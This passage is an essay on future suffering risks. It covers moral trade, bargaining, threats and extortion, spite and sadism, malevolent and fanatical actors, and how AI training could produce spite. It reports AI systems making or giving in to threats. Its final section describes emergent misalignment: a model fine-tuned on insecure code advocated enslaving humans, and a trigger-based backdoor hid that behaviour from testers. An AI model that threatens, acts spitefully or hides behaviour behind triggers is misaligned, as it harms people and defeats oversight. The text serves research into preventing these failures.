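A deal that both sides like can still fail if they do not trust each other. Ord says Victoria needs *factual trust* that Paul has really stopped eating meat, and *counterfactual trust* that he would not have stopped anyway, in which case her money bought nothing. Regular checks can help with factual trust, as can a deposit that Paul would lose if he cheated. But no contract can establish what Paul would have done without it, and even he may not know. Ord suggests that such deals work best between friends and over short periods. He also points out a difficulty for most consequentialists, who would think it wrong to keep an unenforceable promise if breaking it did more good and did not harm their reputation.

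Distance makes checking much harder. Tomasik calculates that if galaxies across the Virgo Supercluster sent representatives to a congress at its centre, one round of talks would take 110 million years. The congress could send inspectors back, but a home galaxy might destroy them, so he thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before anyone sets out. He also suggests mixing the factions in every region, so that they could keep one another in check locally. The arrangement would last only if the parties' goals stayed stable for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard in complex AI systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about the deals themselves, because superintelligent AI might make contracts that nobody could break and find good trades very easily.

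The terms also depend on what would happen without a deal. Suppose Ben's group has only a 20 percent chance of winning the contest, so its fallback is 20 and the fallback for Anna's group is 80. Anna's group would now reject the stricter safeguards, because it would rather fight than accept 75. The Nash product is now 60 × 10 = 600 for the strict safeguards and 50 × 15 = 750 for the looser ones, so the groups settle on the looser ones. Each set of safeguards would still prevent as much suffering as before, but Ben's group has less power to insist on a stricter set.

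This gives each group a reason to strengthen its position before it bargains. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he would not settle early for small concessions. But waiting is a gamble, which he compares to Groupon's decision to refuse a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010. By 2012, Groupon's market value had fallen below that figure. A group can also improve its terms by making the other side's fallback worse, which turns bargaining into threats.

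Groups may also lie about their values. In the even contest, suppose Ben's group says that looser safeguards are worth only 55 to it and strict ones only 60, when the true values are 70 and 80. The Nash products become 5 × 45 = 225, 10 × 40 = 400 and 40 × 25 = 1,000, so the groups adopt the stricter safeguards. The lie raises the true value of the outcome from 80 to 90 for Ben's group and lowers it from 90 to 75 for Anna's. If both groups lie in this way, they may find no settlement that both claim to prefer to the contest. People can also change their behaviour to get a better deal. Someone who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat in the hope that Victoria will pay him to stop.

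Better procedures might help. In *Compromise by "multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) designed one in which two players take turns proposing sets of options, from which the other must choose. They proved that players who choose optimally at every stage will reach a particular efficient compromise, so no referee has to rely on what the players say they value. But the proof relies on a kind of equilibrium normally used for players who know each other's preferences, so the procedure is less helpful if Anna's group cannot tell whether Ben's group is bluffing.

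### Who gets to bargain

All these deals favour the powerful. Tomasik dislikes this but thinks it is unavoidable, since a party that could win a contest will not accept less than it expects to win. Animals and digital minds that cannot bargain will count only if someone bargains for them. If a few people hold all the power, perhaps none of them will share Ben's concern, and then nobody will be able to offer anything for safeguards. Moorhouse and MacAskill have a similar worry that a small group in charge is less likely to include anyone with good values.

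Spreading power widely does not solve the problem if the majority can overrule everyone else. A majority may ban something it does not especially value, even if a minority values it more than anything. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist could see as bans on the best goods money can buy. A majority might also forbid the trades themselves. Minorities would do better with some resources that no vote could take away, because they would then have something to trade.

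Ord thinks any harm that moral trades do to outsiders is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views trade. This is less reassuring when nobody represents the beings most affected.

### One AI for two parties

Anna and Ben might try to avoid endless bargaining by building one AI system that acts for both of them. It could give each party's goals a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum, an approach based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that this design can miss mutual gains if the parties differ in their beliefs about the world as well as their values.

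His example is a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Anna and Ben. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Anna is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Ben is 90 percent sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give Anna the whole cake if it looks red and Ben the whole cake if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, which is better than the 20 from an even split. A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the plan, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys cake.

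Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal for two such parties only if it keeps adjusting their weights. At each step, the AI multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party's beliefs assigned to everything the AI has observed so far. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted total of expected benefits, judging each party's benefit by that party's own beliefs. This in effect settles a series of bets between the parties, with influence over the AI as the stake. If the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's rule is correct. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling bets in a small test environment.

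Small differences in foresight can compound quickly. Suppose Anna and Ben start with equal weights, and each day Anna assigns 60 percent probability to what the AI then observes while Ben assigns it 50 percent. After thirty days, Anna's weight is 1.2³⁰ (about 237) times Ben's. Ben then has almost no influence, even though he agreed to the rule and the AI followed it exactly.

Critch does not recommend this arrangement. In an interview with Filan (2020), he described a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Letting people bet on their own beliefs makes them more willing to share an AI, but those with mistaken beliefs lose out later. The harm he could most easily imagine from his result was that people would all be excited to sign up to a system, and some would end up far worse off because they had misjudged what would happen.

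Calling a deal a *Pareto improvement* is therefore less reassuring when the parties' beliefs differ, as *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, a paper in economic theory, argues. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, they can swap fruit and both really be better off. In the bet on the cake, by contrast, Anna gets 30p on average and Ben gets 30(1 − p), where p is the true chance of red. These add up to 30, so at least one of them gets 15 or less on average, when an even split would have given each of them 20. They both expect to gain only because at least one of them is wrong about the chance of red.

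Such a deal could be dangerous for Ben even if his group is right about suffering. If the group were slightly worse at predicting what the AI would observe, the AI would gradually stop protecting what the group cares about. Critch would like the parties to share information before they commit, which would remove some of the bets. His theorem assumes that they already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which he considers unrealistic. The parties could also guarantee each side a minimum weight, or require the AI to maintain certain safeguards whatever it observes. Since each side expects to win the bets, each would think it was giving something up, but neither could lose everything through a bad forecast.

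### Could a minority prevent most suffering cheaply?

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, the minority who do care could bargain for large improvements, as long as these took few resources. Tomasik hopes for similar bargains over useful computations that cause suffering as a by-product. People who object could offer others stars and planets that they would otherwise have controlled, in exchange for using methods that take slightly more resources but do not hurt anyone.

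A minority can sometimes compensate everyone else for switching to painless methods. Suppose the minority holds 1 percent of all resources, and the switch would take 0.5 percent of everyone else's. Full compensation would then take about half of the minority's share. If the switch took 5 percent, the minority's entire share would cover only about a fifth of the change. These amounts are the least that the others would accept. If they know how much the minority cares, they can ask for more, and some may plan painful activities just so that someone will pay them to stop.

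The case for moral trade is most convincing when suffering is a side effect that nobody values. Even then, people who want to reduce suffering need to know which computations can suffer, a question philosophers dispute, and they need a way to check that their trading partners have really changed their methods. Trading partners will want more in return if they value the very thing that causes the suffering, as some deep ecologists value wild predators. Trades that prevent careless harm also do little about harm that someone inflicts to carry out a threat.

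MacAskill thinks moral trade is the most likely route to a near-best future, but he is hopeful about it "at least when putting s-risks to the side", which he calls a big caveat. Despite this hope, his best guess is that the future's expected value, if humanity survives, is only 5 to 10 percent of what it could be.

Trade could plausibly prevent a great deal of by-product suffering while requiring others to give up little, if people who care about that suffering have a secure share of power when the main deals are made. Whether it would prevent *most* future suffering is unclear, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how much will come from by-products and how much from conflict or cruelty.

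## Threats aimed at what others care about

The differences in values that make moral trade possible also make threats possible. Someone indifferent to animals can offer to stop eating them in return for a donation, but can also threaten to hurt more of them unless someone donates.

### Threats, offers, warnings and punishments

A threat is a commitment to harm another party unless that party gives something up, when the threatener would not otherwise want to cause the harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who tells Bob to leave the local market or face $100 worth of negative advertising. The rival would use the advertisements only to put pressure on Bob. If Bob refuses and the rival goes ahead, the rival wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

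An offer can have the same wording as a threat. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scott Anderson notes that "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the usual distinction, which is that an offer would make people better off if they comply, while a threat would make them worse off if they do not.

A warning concerns harm that the speaker does not control or would have reason to cause anyway. Suppose a firm says it will move abroad if taxes rise. This is a warning if moving would then save the firm money, but a threat if the firm would lose money by moving and says this only to keep taxes down.

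Punishment is a response to something a person has already done, and it can come without being announced beforehand. It overlaps with threats when a state announces a penalty and later imposes it. A police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is also making a threat, even though it is legitimate, because the definition doesn't require a threat to be wrong.

Most philosophers who write about coercion follow a 1969 article by Robert Nozick in saying that a threat coerces someone only if that person gives in. This definition suits their usual questions, such as whether a contract signed under pressure is valid. Anyone worried about future suffering has more reason to study threats that fail, because a threatener has no need to carry out a threat that works.

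### Worse off than what?

We need a baseline to say that a threat would make someone worse off. Nozick used the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner beats a slave every day for no reason, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

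Michael Gorr thought the recipient's preferences should then settle every case. But most customers would prefer free electricity, and few people think a power company coerces its customers by cutting off those who do not pay. Alan Wertheimer instead asked whether the proposal would leave people worse off than they ought to be, which often means asking whether it would violate their rights. Wertheimer's test gives sensible answers in many legal disputes. But it implies that a passer-by who demands a fortune for easily rescuing a drowning stranger makes no threat if the stranger has no right to be rescued, as Anderson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

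A test based on rights also works poorly for threats against third parties. If Alice threatens to mistreat her own animals because Bob cares about them, she may not be violating any of Bob's rights. "Harmful to another party" therefore has to mean worse by that party's own values.

The definition of a threat suggests a different baseline, namely what the proposer would do if there were nothing to gain from the other party's response. This gives plausible answers in several hard cases:

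- An employer who says "do your job or I will fire you" would want to replace an idle worker anyway, so this is not a threat. An employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" would otherwise keep the employee, so this is one.
- A blackmailer who would otherwise keep quiet makes a threat, even though reporting a crime is legitimate.
- A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before. A university handout on Harry Frankfurt's view, *Coercion* (2026), uses this case against Nozick's baseline, since the merchant is only making a poorer offer. He would not give his goods away in any case, so the definition agrees.
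- Smith watches television, Jones strongly disapproves, and Smith proposes to stop for a fee. Gorr counts this as coercive. On the definition here, it is an offer if Smith enjoys television and a threat if he switches it on only so that Jones will pay him.

The slave case is more uncomfortable. This owner would beat the slave anyway, so the proposal counts as an offer under the definition, even though the owner wrongs the slave terribly and most people would say the slave is coerced. The definition therefore misses some of what is wrong with coercion, but it does identify the harms that refusing to concede could deter. Someone who hurts others only to win concessions will stop if nobody ever concedes, whereas this owner would keep beating the slave.

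In practice, motives are hard to see, since someone who wants payment for stopping a cruel practice has reason to pretend to enjoy it. Baumann writes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that threats are quite difficult to distinguish from mutually beneficial trade, and suggests that teaching AI systems to tell them apart may be a critical problem in preventing the worst outcomes.

### How compassion can be exploited

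Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, describe a case in which Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will then use for things he does not value. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

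Alice can pressure Bob by threatening to hurt animals he has never seen, even if he is rich and well defended. The same threat would not work on someone who cared only about himself. The more beings Bob cares about, the more ways there are to threaten him, and the animals have no say in whether he gives in. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

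Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop providing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about this, because threatening to cause a specific harm usually gives more leverage with the same resources. Baumann adds that an AI system in charge of important resources might be a tempting target for other AI systems. If that system had learned what humans care about, the others could threaten it by threatening people.

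The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in its 2019 preface that threats by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering".

### A numerical example

Suppose Alice demands 20 from Bob. If she carried out her threat, she would lose 5 and Bob would lose 100, measured by his own values. If Bob gives in with probability q, and Alice always carries out the threat when he refuses, her average gain is 20q − 5(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 20 percent. Bob's average loss is 20q + 100(1 − q).

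| Chance that Bob gives in | Alice's average gain from threatening | Bob's average loss if she threatens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 | 100 |
| 20% | 0 | 84 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 76 |
| 60% | 10 | 52 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 |

If Bob has a 30 percent chance of giving in, Alice gains only 2.5 on average, while Bob loses 76. Once she has made the threat, Bob does better the more likely he is to give in. But if she knows that the chance is below 20 percent, she has no reason to threaten him, and he loses nothing. He does worst just above 20 percent, because he gives in often enough to attract threats but still refuses most of them.

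The 30 percent could also describe a group. Suppose three people in ten always give in and seven never do, and Alice cannot tell them apart. If she threatens all ten, she collects 60 and spends 35 on carrying out seven threats. The seven who refuse suffer 700 worth of harm between them, because the three who give in make threats profitable.

This gets worse when Alice loses less by carrying out the threat. If she lost only 1, she would gain on average from making the threat whenever the chance of Bob giving in was above about 5 percent.

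### Could executed threats cause most future suffering?

The argument that they could has four premises:

1. Some agents will be able to make threats against what others care about.
2. Their targets will sometimes have good reason to believe them.
3. Threateners will carry out some of these threats.
4. The harm will take few resources to produce.

If all four premises are true, a small part of a very large economy could cause an enormous amount of suffering. A threatener has a reason to choose something the target finds terrible, whereas suffering that is only a by-product need not be intense. Each premise faces a serious objection.

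**Law could forbid threats.** Most legal systems already punish extortion and blackmail, and many release people from contracts signed under duress. A future civilisation might enforce such rules much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that existing laws do not exclude every threat to make the world worse, which suggests that the line may be very hard to draw objectively. If Alice may lawfully keep animals in bad conditions, a court would have to decide whether she would have kept so many if Bob had not cared. Nor can the law ban all conditional harm, because it relies on the threat of punishment. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that groups with different values would all accept a system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable. Law looks much more promising where everyone is subject to a common authority than between independent powers.

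**A rational agent will not carry out a threat if doing so would leave it worse off.** Once Bob has refused, Alice would lose 5 by hurting the animals and gain nothing. If Bob knows that she is rational, he can ignore her threat. The version of Clifton's agenda that the Effective Altruism Foundation posted online states this in terms of *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which requires each player's plan to be rational at every stage, including after a refusal. In a single encounter between such players, nobody carries out a threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling was interested in threats of this kind, which commit a country to something it might prefer not to do. He contrasted them with Churchill's statement that the British would fight on the beaches, since nobody thought Churchill had recalculated whether to fight before he said it.

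The agenda gives three reasons why an agent might carry out a threat even when doing so leaves it worse off. First, an agent that expects many encounters may do so to build a reputation. Second, people sometimes punish others at their own expense. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. People typically reject unfair splits, even though they would get more money by accepting. AI systems might acquire similar habits in training, or humans might still be making decisions for them. Third, an agent can commit itself in advance to carrying out the threat, like the driver in Chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

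The agenda also mentions that AI might make threats less believable, because AI systems lack the signals that humans evolved for showing their intentions, such as visible anger. The objection therefore applies mainly to a one-off threat from an agent that can still change its mind, and much less to an agent that has visibly committed itself to carrying out its threat.

**Victims can adopt a policy of refusing.** If Bob can also commit himself, he can promise never to pay. The table shows the results when each side chooses its policy without seeing the other's, with Alice's payoff listed first.

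| | Bob will give in | Bob will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens** | 20, −20 | −5, −100 |
| **Alice does not threaten** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes in which neither side randomizes. In one, Alice threatens and Bob gives in. In the other, Alice makes no threat because Bob would refuse. The second is much better for Bob, and if every possible victim could reach it, executed threats would largely disappear. The danger is that Alice and Bob each aim for the outcome they prefer, and she threatens while he refuses.

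This can happen if Alice commits herself before she learns of Bob's policy. She could make a commitment that lapses if Bob has bound himself to refuse, but then every target would bind itself to refuse, so she has a reason to leave that exception out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the same reasoning for AI systems that make incompatible demands. Each may keep its commitment unconditional for fear that the other would exploit any willingness to back down.

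Refusal also has to be credible. When the threat arrives, giving in would leave Bob 20 worse off and refusing may leave him 100 worse off, so he needs to commit in advance, just as Alice does. His compassion makes this harder, because the animals would suffer if he refused and Alice carried out her threat. Baumann adds that a policy of refusal leaves threateners worse off, which gives them a reason to punish anyone who adopts one. He still thinks that strong commitments not to give in might be valuable. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless, are meant to limit the damage if refusal fails.

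Experiments with language models give little reason to expect a sensible policy by default. In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others gave in even to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect that training data contain few pointless threats, so models respond as if the target must have some reason to mind. The researchers had to change the instructions to get more varied responses and to stop models from giving in to pointless threats. These were older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current systems may behave differently. But if new instructions can change whether a model gives in, its past refusals give a threatener little reason to expect it to refuse again.

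**A threatener only needs to threaten enough harm to make the victim give in.** If Bob were certain that Alice would follow through, a threat of 25 would be enough to get 20 from him. Alice would also rather use her resources for her own goals than for hurting animals. These are reasons to doubt that threateners would cause as much suffering as they could. But if Bob doubts that Alice will follow through, she may need to make a bigger threat. If he thinks there is a one in four chance that she will, a threat of 25 gives him an expected loss of only 6.25, so he refuses. A threat of 100 gives him an expected loss of 25, so he gives in. Baumann likewise expects that a threatener may sometimes want to make a threat as big as possible.

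The premise about executed threats is the most uncertain. Agents that can bind themselves and read one another's commitments might end up in a world where nobody gives in to threats or makes them. Executed threats seem more likely while some victims still give in, or while agents can make commitments faster than others can verify them. Even then, threats would be a main source of suffering only if they caused more of it than by-products and cruelty do. One reader, in a summary posted under the Center's preface, found it plausible that extortion could play an important role in the worst outcomes, but worried more about AI systems that behave badly in unfamiliar situations and resist correction.

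Little public research exists that could settle the matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who have not studied the issue in depth, say that researchers are reluctant to share their work widely because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely. This caution is reasonable, but outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind the concern.

### What executed threats do to the value of the future

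Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources. How good that future is depends on how a moral view weighs bad things against good ones. Suppose threats use 1 percent of all resources to produce the worst outcomes possible, and the rest produce the best. If goods and bads count equally, the future achieves 99 − 1 = 98 percent of its possible value. If bads count 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, and the future is worse than nothing. With Ben's exchange rate of 1,000, it would be −901. The same arithmetic applies if bads count no more than goods but take far fewer resources to produce.

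It also matters whether a view is *bounded*, meaning that there is a limit to how good the future can be, however many resources people have. Suppose this limit is 100, and a future contains 1,000 units of good and 50 of bad. If the limit applies to the net total of 950, the future still reaches the maximum of 100. If the limit applies only to the good, the 50 units of bad are subtracted from 100, and extra happiness cannot make up for them.

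The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's judgements about whether trade and compromise would lead to a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value it could.

| Moral view | Outlook when some resources go to executed threats |
|---|---|
| Bounded, goods and bads combined, bads do not weigh heavily | Mostly-great future likely |
| Bounded, goods and bads combined, bads weigh heavily | Mostly-great future unlikely |
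| Bounded, counted separately, with a limit on bads at least as large as the limit on goods | Probably no better than zero overall |
| Bounded, counted separately, with no limit on bads or a much larger one | Probably worse than nothing |
| Unbounded, bads do not weigh heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view can easily share resources with others |
| Unbounded, bads weigh heavily | Mostly-great future unlikely |

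Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people could prevent such threats, trade would fall short only on views where value keeps rising in proportion to resources. They are highly uncertain which moral view is correct, and most of the views they consider are sensitive to threats being carried out, so they conclude that we should try hard to prevent such threats even if this requires sacrifices.

How much prevention is worth depends on those weights. Suppose a safeguard would use up 5 percent of all resources but stop every threat in the example. People who count goods and bads equally would reject it, because it would leave them with 95 instead of 98. Those who count bads 100 times as much would accept it, because they would get 95 instead of −1. Someone unsure which view is right could average the two scores, weighted by how likely they think each view is. They would then favour the safeguard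 if they gave the second view more than about a 3 percent chance. But this averaging assumes that the two views' scores share a scale, and how to compare moral views in this way is disputed.

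## Agents that value the suffering of others

Alice threatens Bob's animals only to win concessions, so she would stop if nobody ever gave in. Other agents want the harm itself, so refusing to give in does nothing to discourage them.

### Indifference, spite, sadism, retribution and fanaticism

An *indifferent* agent gives other people's suffering no weight. A mining company that poisons a river to save money is indifferent to the villagers downstream, and would switch to a clean process if one became cheaper. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines *spite* as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. A farmer who spends money to ruin a neighbour's crop, without expecting to sell more of his own, is spiteful. *Sadism* means taking pleasure in others' pain, like a guard who torments prisoners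 for fun. A sadist needs a victim that can suffer, whereas a spiteful agent might be satisfied with melting down a paperclip maximiser's paperclips, even if the maximiser felt nothing.

Someone who wants *retribution* values harm to wrongdoers. Suppose a murderer is dying alone on an island, and nobody will learn what happens to him. Making him suffer would deter no one, but a retributivist may still want it. Macé and colleagues count this as a conditional form of spite. Vengefulness may have evolved in humans because it deters attacks, but Macé and colleagues cite evidence that people take revenge in economic games even when they know they will not meet the other player again.

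A *fanatic* harms people for the sake of a cause he is certain about. An inquisitor may burn a heretic without enjoying it, because he is sure God requires it. A mining company whose work harms people would take money to stop, but the inquisitor might be insulted by the offer.

### How spite makes fighting attractive

Let x_A and x_B be the material payoffs of two parties, A and B. If A is spiteful, it maximises

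U_A = x_A − s·x_B,

where s is the weight that A gives to B's loss. If s is 0.1, A will give up 1 to make B lose anything more than 10.

Even a weight this small can make Alice willing to accept a loss in order to harm Bob. If she hurts the animals, she loses 5 and Bob loses 100. With s = 0.1, her utility rises by −5 + 0.1 × 100 = 5, although both are materially worse off. Any weight above 0.05 has this effect. She would now hurt the animals even if she expected no concession, so her demand is no longer a threat in the sense defined earlier, and Bob gains nothing from a reputation for refusing. She would stop for a payment of 5, which is worth 5.5 to her because she also values Bob's loss of the money. If Bob can pay only 4, which is worth 4.4 to her, she would refuse because she gains more from hurting the animals.

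Spite on both sides also narrows the range of peaceful settlements. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, war was worth 45 to A and 25 to B. The table shows the effect of giving both sides the same spite weight.

| Spite weight | Smallest share A accepts | Smallest share B accepts | Width of bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 35 | 10 |
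| 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.2, for example, A values war at 45 − 0.2 × 25 = 40 and an even split at 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 40, so A is indifferent between them. With a weight of 1, each side cares only about the difference between the two payoffs. Whatever one side gains, the other loses, so no settlement can leave both better off than war.

Better communication and commitment prevent war by helping the parties reach a settlement they all prefer to fighting. They remain useful at a weight of 0.2, although the narrower range of such settlements leaves less room for misjudgement. At a weight of 1 they achieve nothing, because full disclosure would only show each side how much the other wants it to lose, and neither would have a reason to sign a binding treaty. Clifton describes a similar problem with *unforgiving* agents, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept anything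 but their preferred settlement. Such extremes seem unlikely to Clifton, but milder versions make every other cause of conflict more dangerous.

Sadism can also cause suffering without conflict. A sadist who rules unopposed does not need to bargain with his victims. Two sadistic rulers could sign a well-enforced peace treaty that left each free to torment his own subjects.

### Malevolent people in power

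In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) studied the danger from people with very high levels of some or all of four "dark" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (callousness, boldness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. The traits tend to occur together, and each exists on a continuum. For example, many people enjoy seeing a political opponent embarrassed, but few enjoy watching torture.

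Althaus and Baumann's main historical cases are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler ordered a film of the slow hanging of men who had plotted to kill him, and Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann argue that such people are more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining. If such a person controlled advanced AI and could live indefinitely as a digital copy, there might be nobody left to restrain them.

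Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. Political instability could also explain both the atrocities and the rise of ruthless leaders, and power may corrupt. Althaus and Baumann accept much of this. They think extremist ideologies have plausibly influenced history much more than individual personalities have, and they say the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risks, such as war and arms races, is fairly weak. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. They also think leaders' personalities receive less attention than ideology, so extra work on personality could achieve more.

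They mainly propose developing tests of malevolence that people cannot easily cheat. Most current tests are interviews or questionnaires, in which a clever candidate can lie. A standard checklist for psychopathy also gives points for impulsiveness, although a callous person with good self-control is probably more dangerous. Reports from former colleagues might help. Brain scans that detect pleasure at the sight of pain might also help, but making them reliable would require a lot of scientific progress.

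Even a good test for malevolence would misjudge many people. Suppose 1 in 100 candidates for high office is malevolent, and a test detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 candidates, it would flag 9 malevolent people and about 50 others. Althaus and Baumann also warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths.

Other proposals involve future technology. Developers could screen the first people whose brains they copy into computers, and the people whose feedback guides powerful AI systems. If parents come to select embryos for other traits, they could also avoid those with an extreme genetic risk of dark traits. A regime could use the same methods to select against rebelliousness. Althaus and Baumann do not advocate genetic enhancement and think public campaigning for this kind of selection would be premature.

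The advisory organisation 80,000 Hours judges in *Risks from malevolent actors* that work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities than for its top priorities. *Breaking the cycle of trauma and tyranny*, a reply to Althaus and Baumann, objects to their emphasis on screening and proposes intervening at four points in the cycle. Checks and balances, which Althaus and Baumann also support, have the advantage of limiting a dangerous ruler whether his character, ideology or office made him dangerous.

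### Ideological fanaticism

A later essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, focuses on belief rather than personality. It describes fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a belief that humanity is divided into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. The most dangerous fanatics have all three traits, since a Nazi who remained open to evidence could change his mind, and someone who hates but rejects violence does less harm. Fanaticism overlaps with malevolence, but many fanatics are willing to die for their cause, while malevolent people usually put themselves first.

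The essay counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo. It attributes 174 million deaths to fanatical actors, or 69 percent of the deaths from mass violence since 1800 that it analyses. These figures depend on many debatable judgements, such as splitting the Second World War into three entries. The essay's authors, who are not historians, say they are unsure about many of their classifications.

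One reader of the essay objected that the Mongols built an empire by mass killing without much ideology, and that imbalances of power explain such atrocities better. The reply was that a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and would in principle be open to compromise, while a fanatic may reject all compromise as betrayal and believe that his enemies deserve eternal torment. This answers the objection for the very worst futures, but not for mass killing in general. Another reader cited the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, with Western encouragement, as evidence that people can commit mass violence in the name of freedom and rational order.

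According to the essay, fanatics are more likely to disappear than to win completely, but they could also permanently hold a small part of space. Even 1 percent of the accessible universe could contain astronomical suffering. Stronger neighbours might not intervene if defence were much easier than attack, just as nuclear weapons help protect North Korea today.

### How training could make an AI spiteful

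Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might produce spite in AI systems. Spite can improve an agent's bargaining position. In the table above, A would accept a share of 45 without spite, but refuses any share below 50 if its spite has a weight of 0.2. If B knows this, B has to offer more. Training that rewards good bargaining results could therefore favour spite.

Developers might also reward harm directly by selecting systems on relative performance. Suppose a system can either earn 10 points while its rival earns 11, or sabotage the rival and earn 6 while the rival earns 3. Developers who reward the system's own score will favour the first option, while those who reward it for beating the rival will favour sabotage.

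An AI could also learn spite by imitating vengeful people, or by extending a useful habit too far. For example, AI systems in training might avoid conflict because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anyone, the punishment never happens, so training never makes it less harsh.

*Constant-sum* games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, are a particular concern. Developers already use them. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains language agents in two-player conversation games that typically give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If the payoffs add up to C, a spiteful agent's utility is

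x_A − s(C − x_A) = (1 + s)x_A − sC.

In a zero-sum game, a spiteful agent does best by maximising its own payoff, however much weight it gives to the other player's loss. It therefore behaves the same way as an agent that cares only about its own payoff, and earns the same reward. A tester could tell them apart only in a game that isn't zero-sum, such as a choice between 5 for each player and 5 for oneself with nothing for the other.

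Whether such training makes a system spiteful in other settings is therefore an empirical question. The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated it using reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, but its 2025 annual review described this work as unpublished and gave no results.

Macé and colleagues suggest rewarding absolute rather than relative performance, replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering vengeful examples out of training data. They are not confident that this would work if developers had otherwise failed to control a system's goals, because nobody knows how much early habits shape its final goals. Removing spite could also leave a well-meaning AI with worse deals, although they expect the effect to be small. Developers would still want AI systems to punish some bad behaviour, so they need tests that distinguish deterrence from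 a desire to hurt.

### Emergent misalignment

Malicious behaviour can also appear after training that involves no rival. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o further on 6,000 artificial coding tasks to write code with security flaws. The results appear in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about their paper in *Nature*. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. When asked questions unrelated to coding, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

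They also ran comparisons to find the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by another group, notes that the effect did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and its apparent purpose mattered. In another experiment, the models learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. They then gave misaligned answers only with that trigger, so a tester who did not know about it would have missed the problem.

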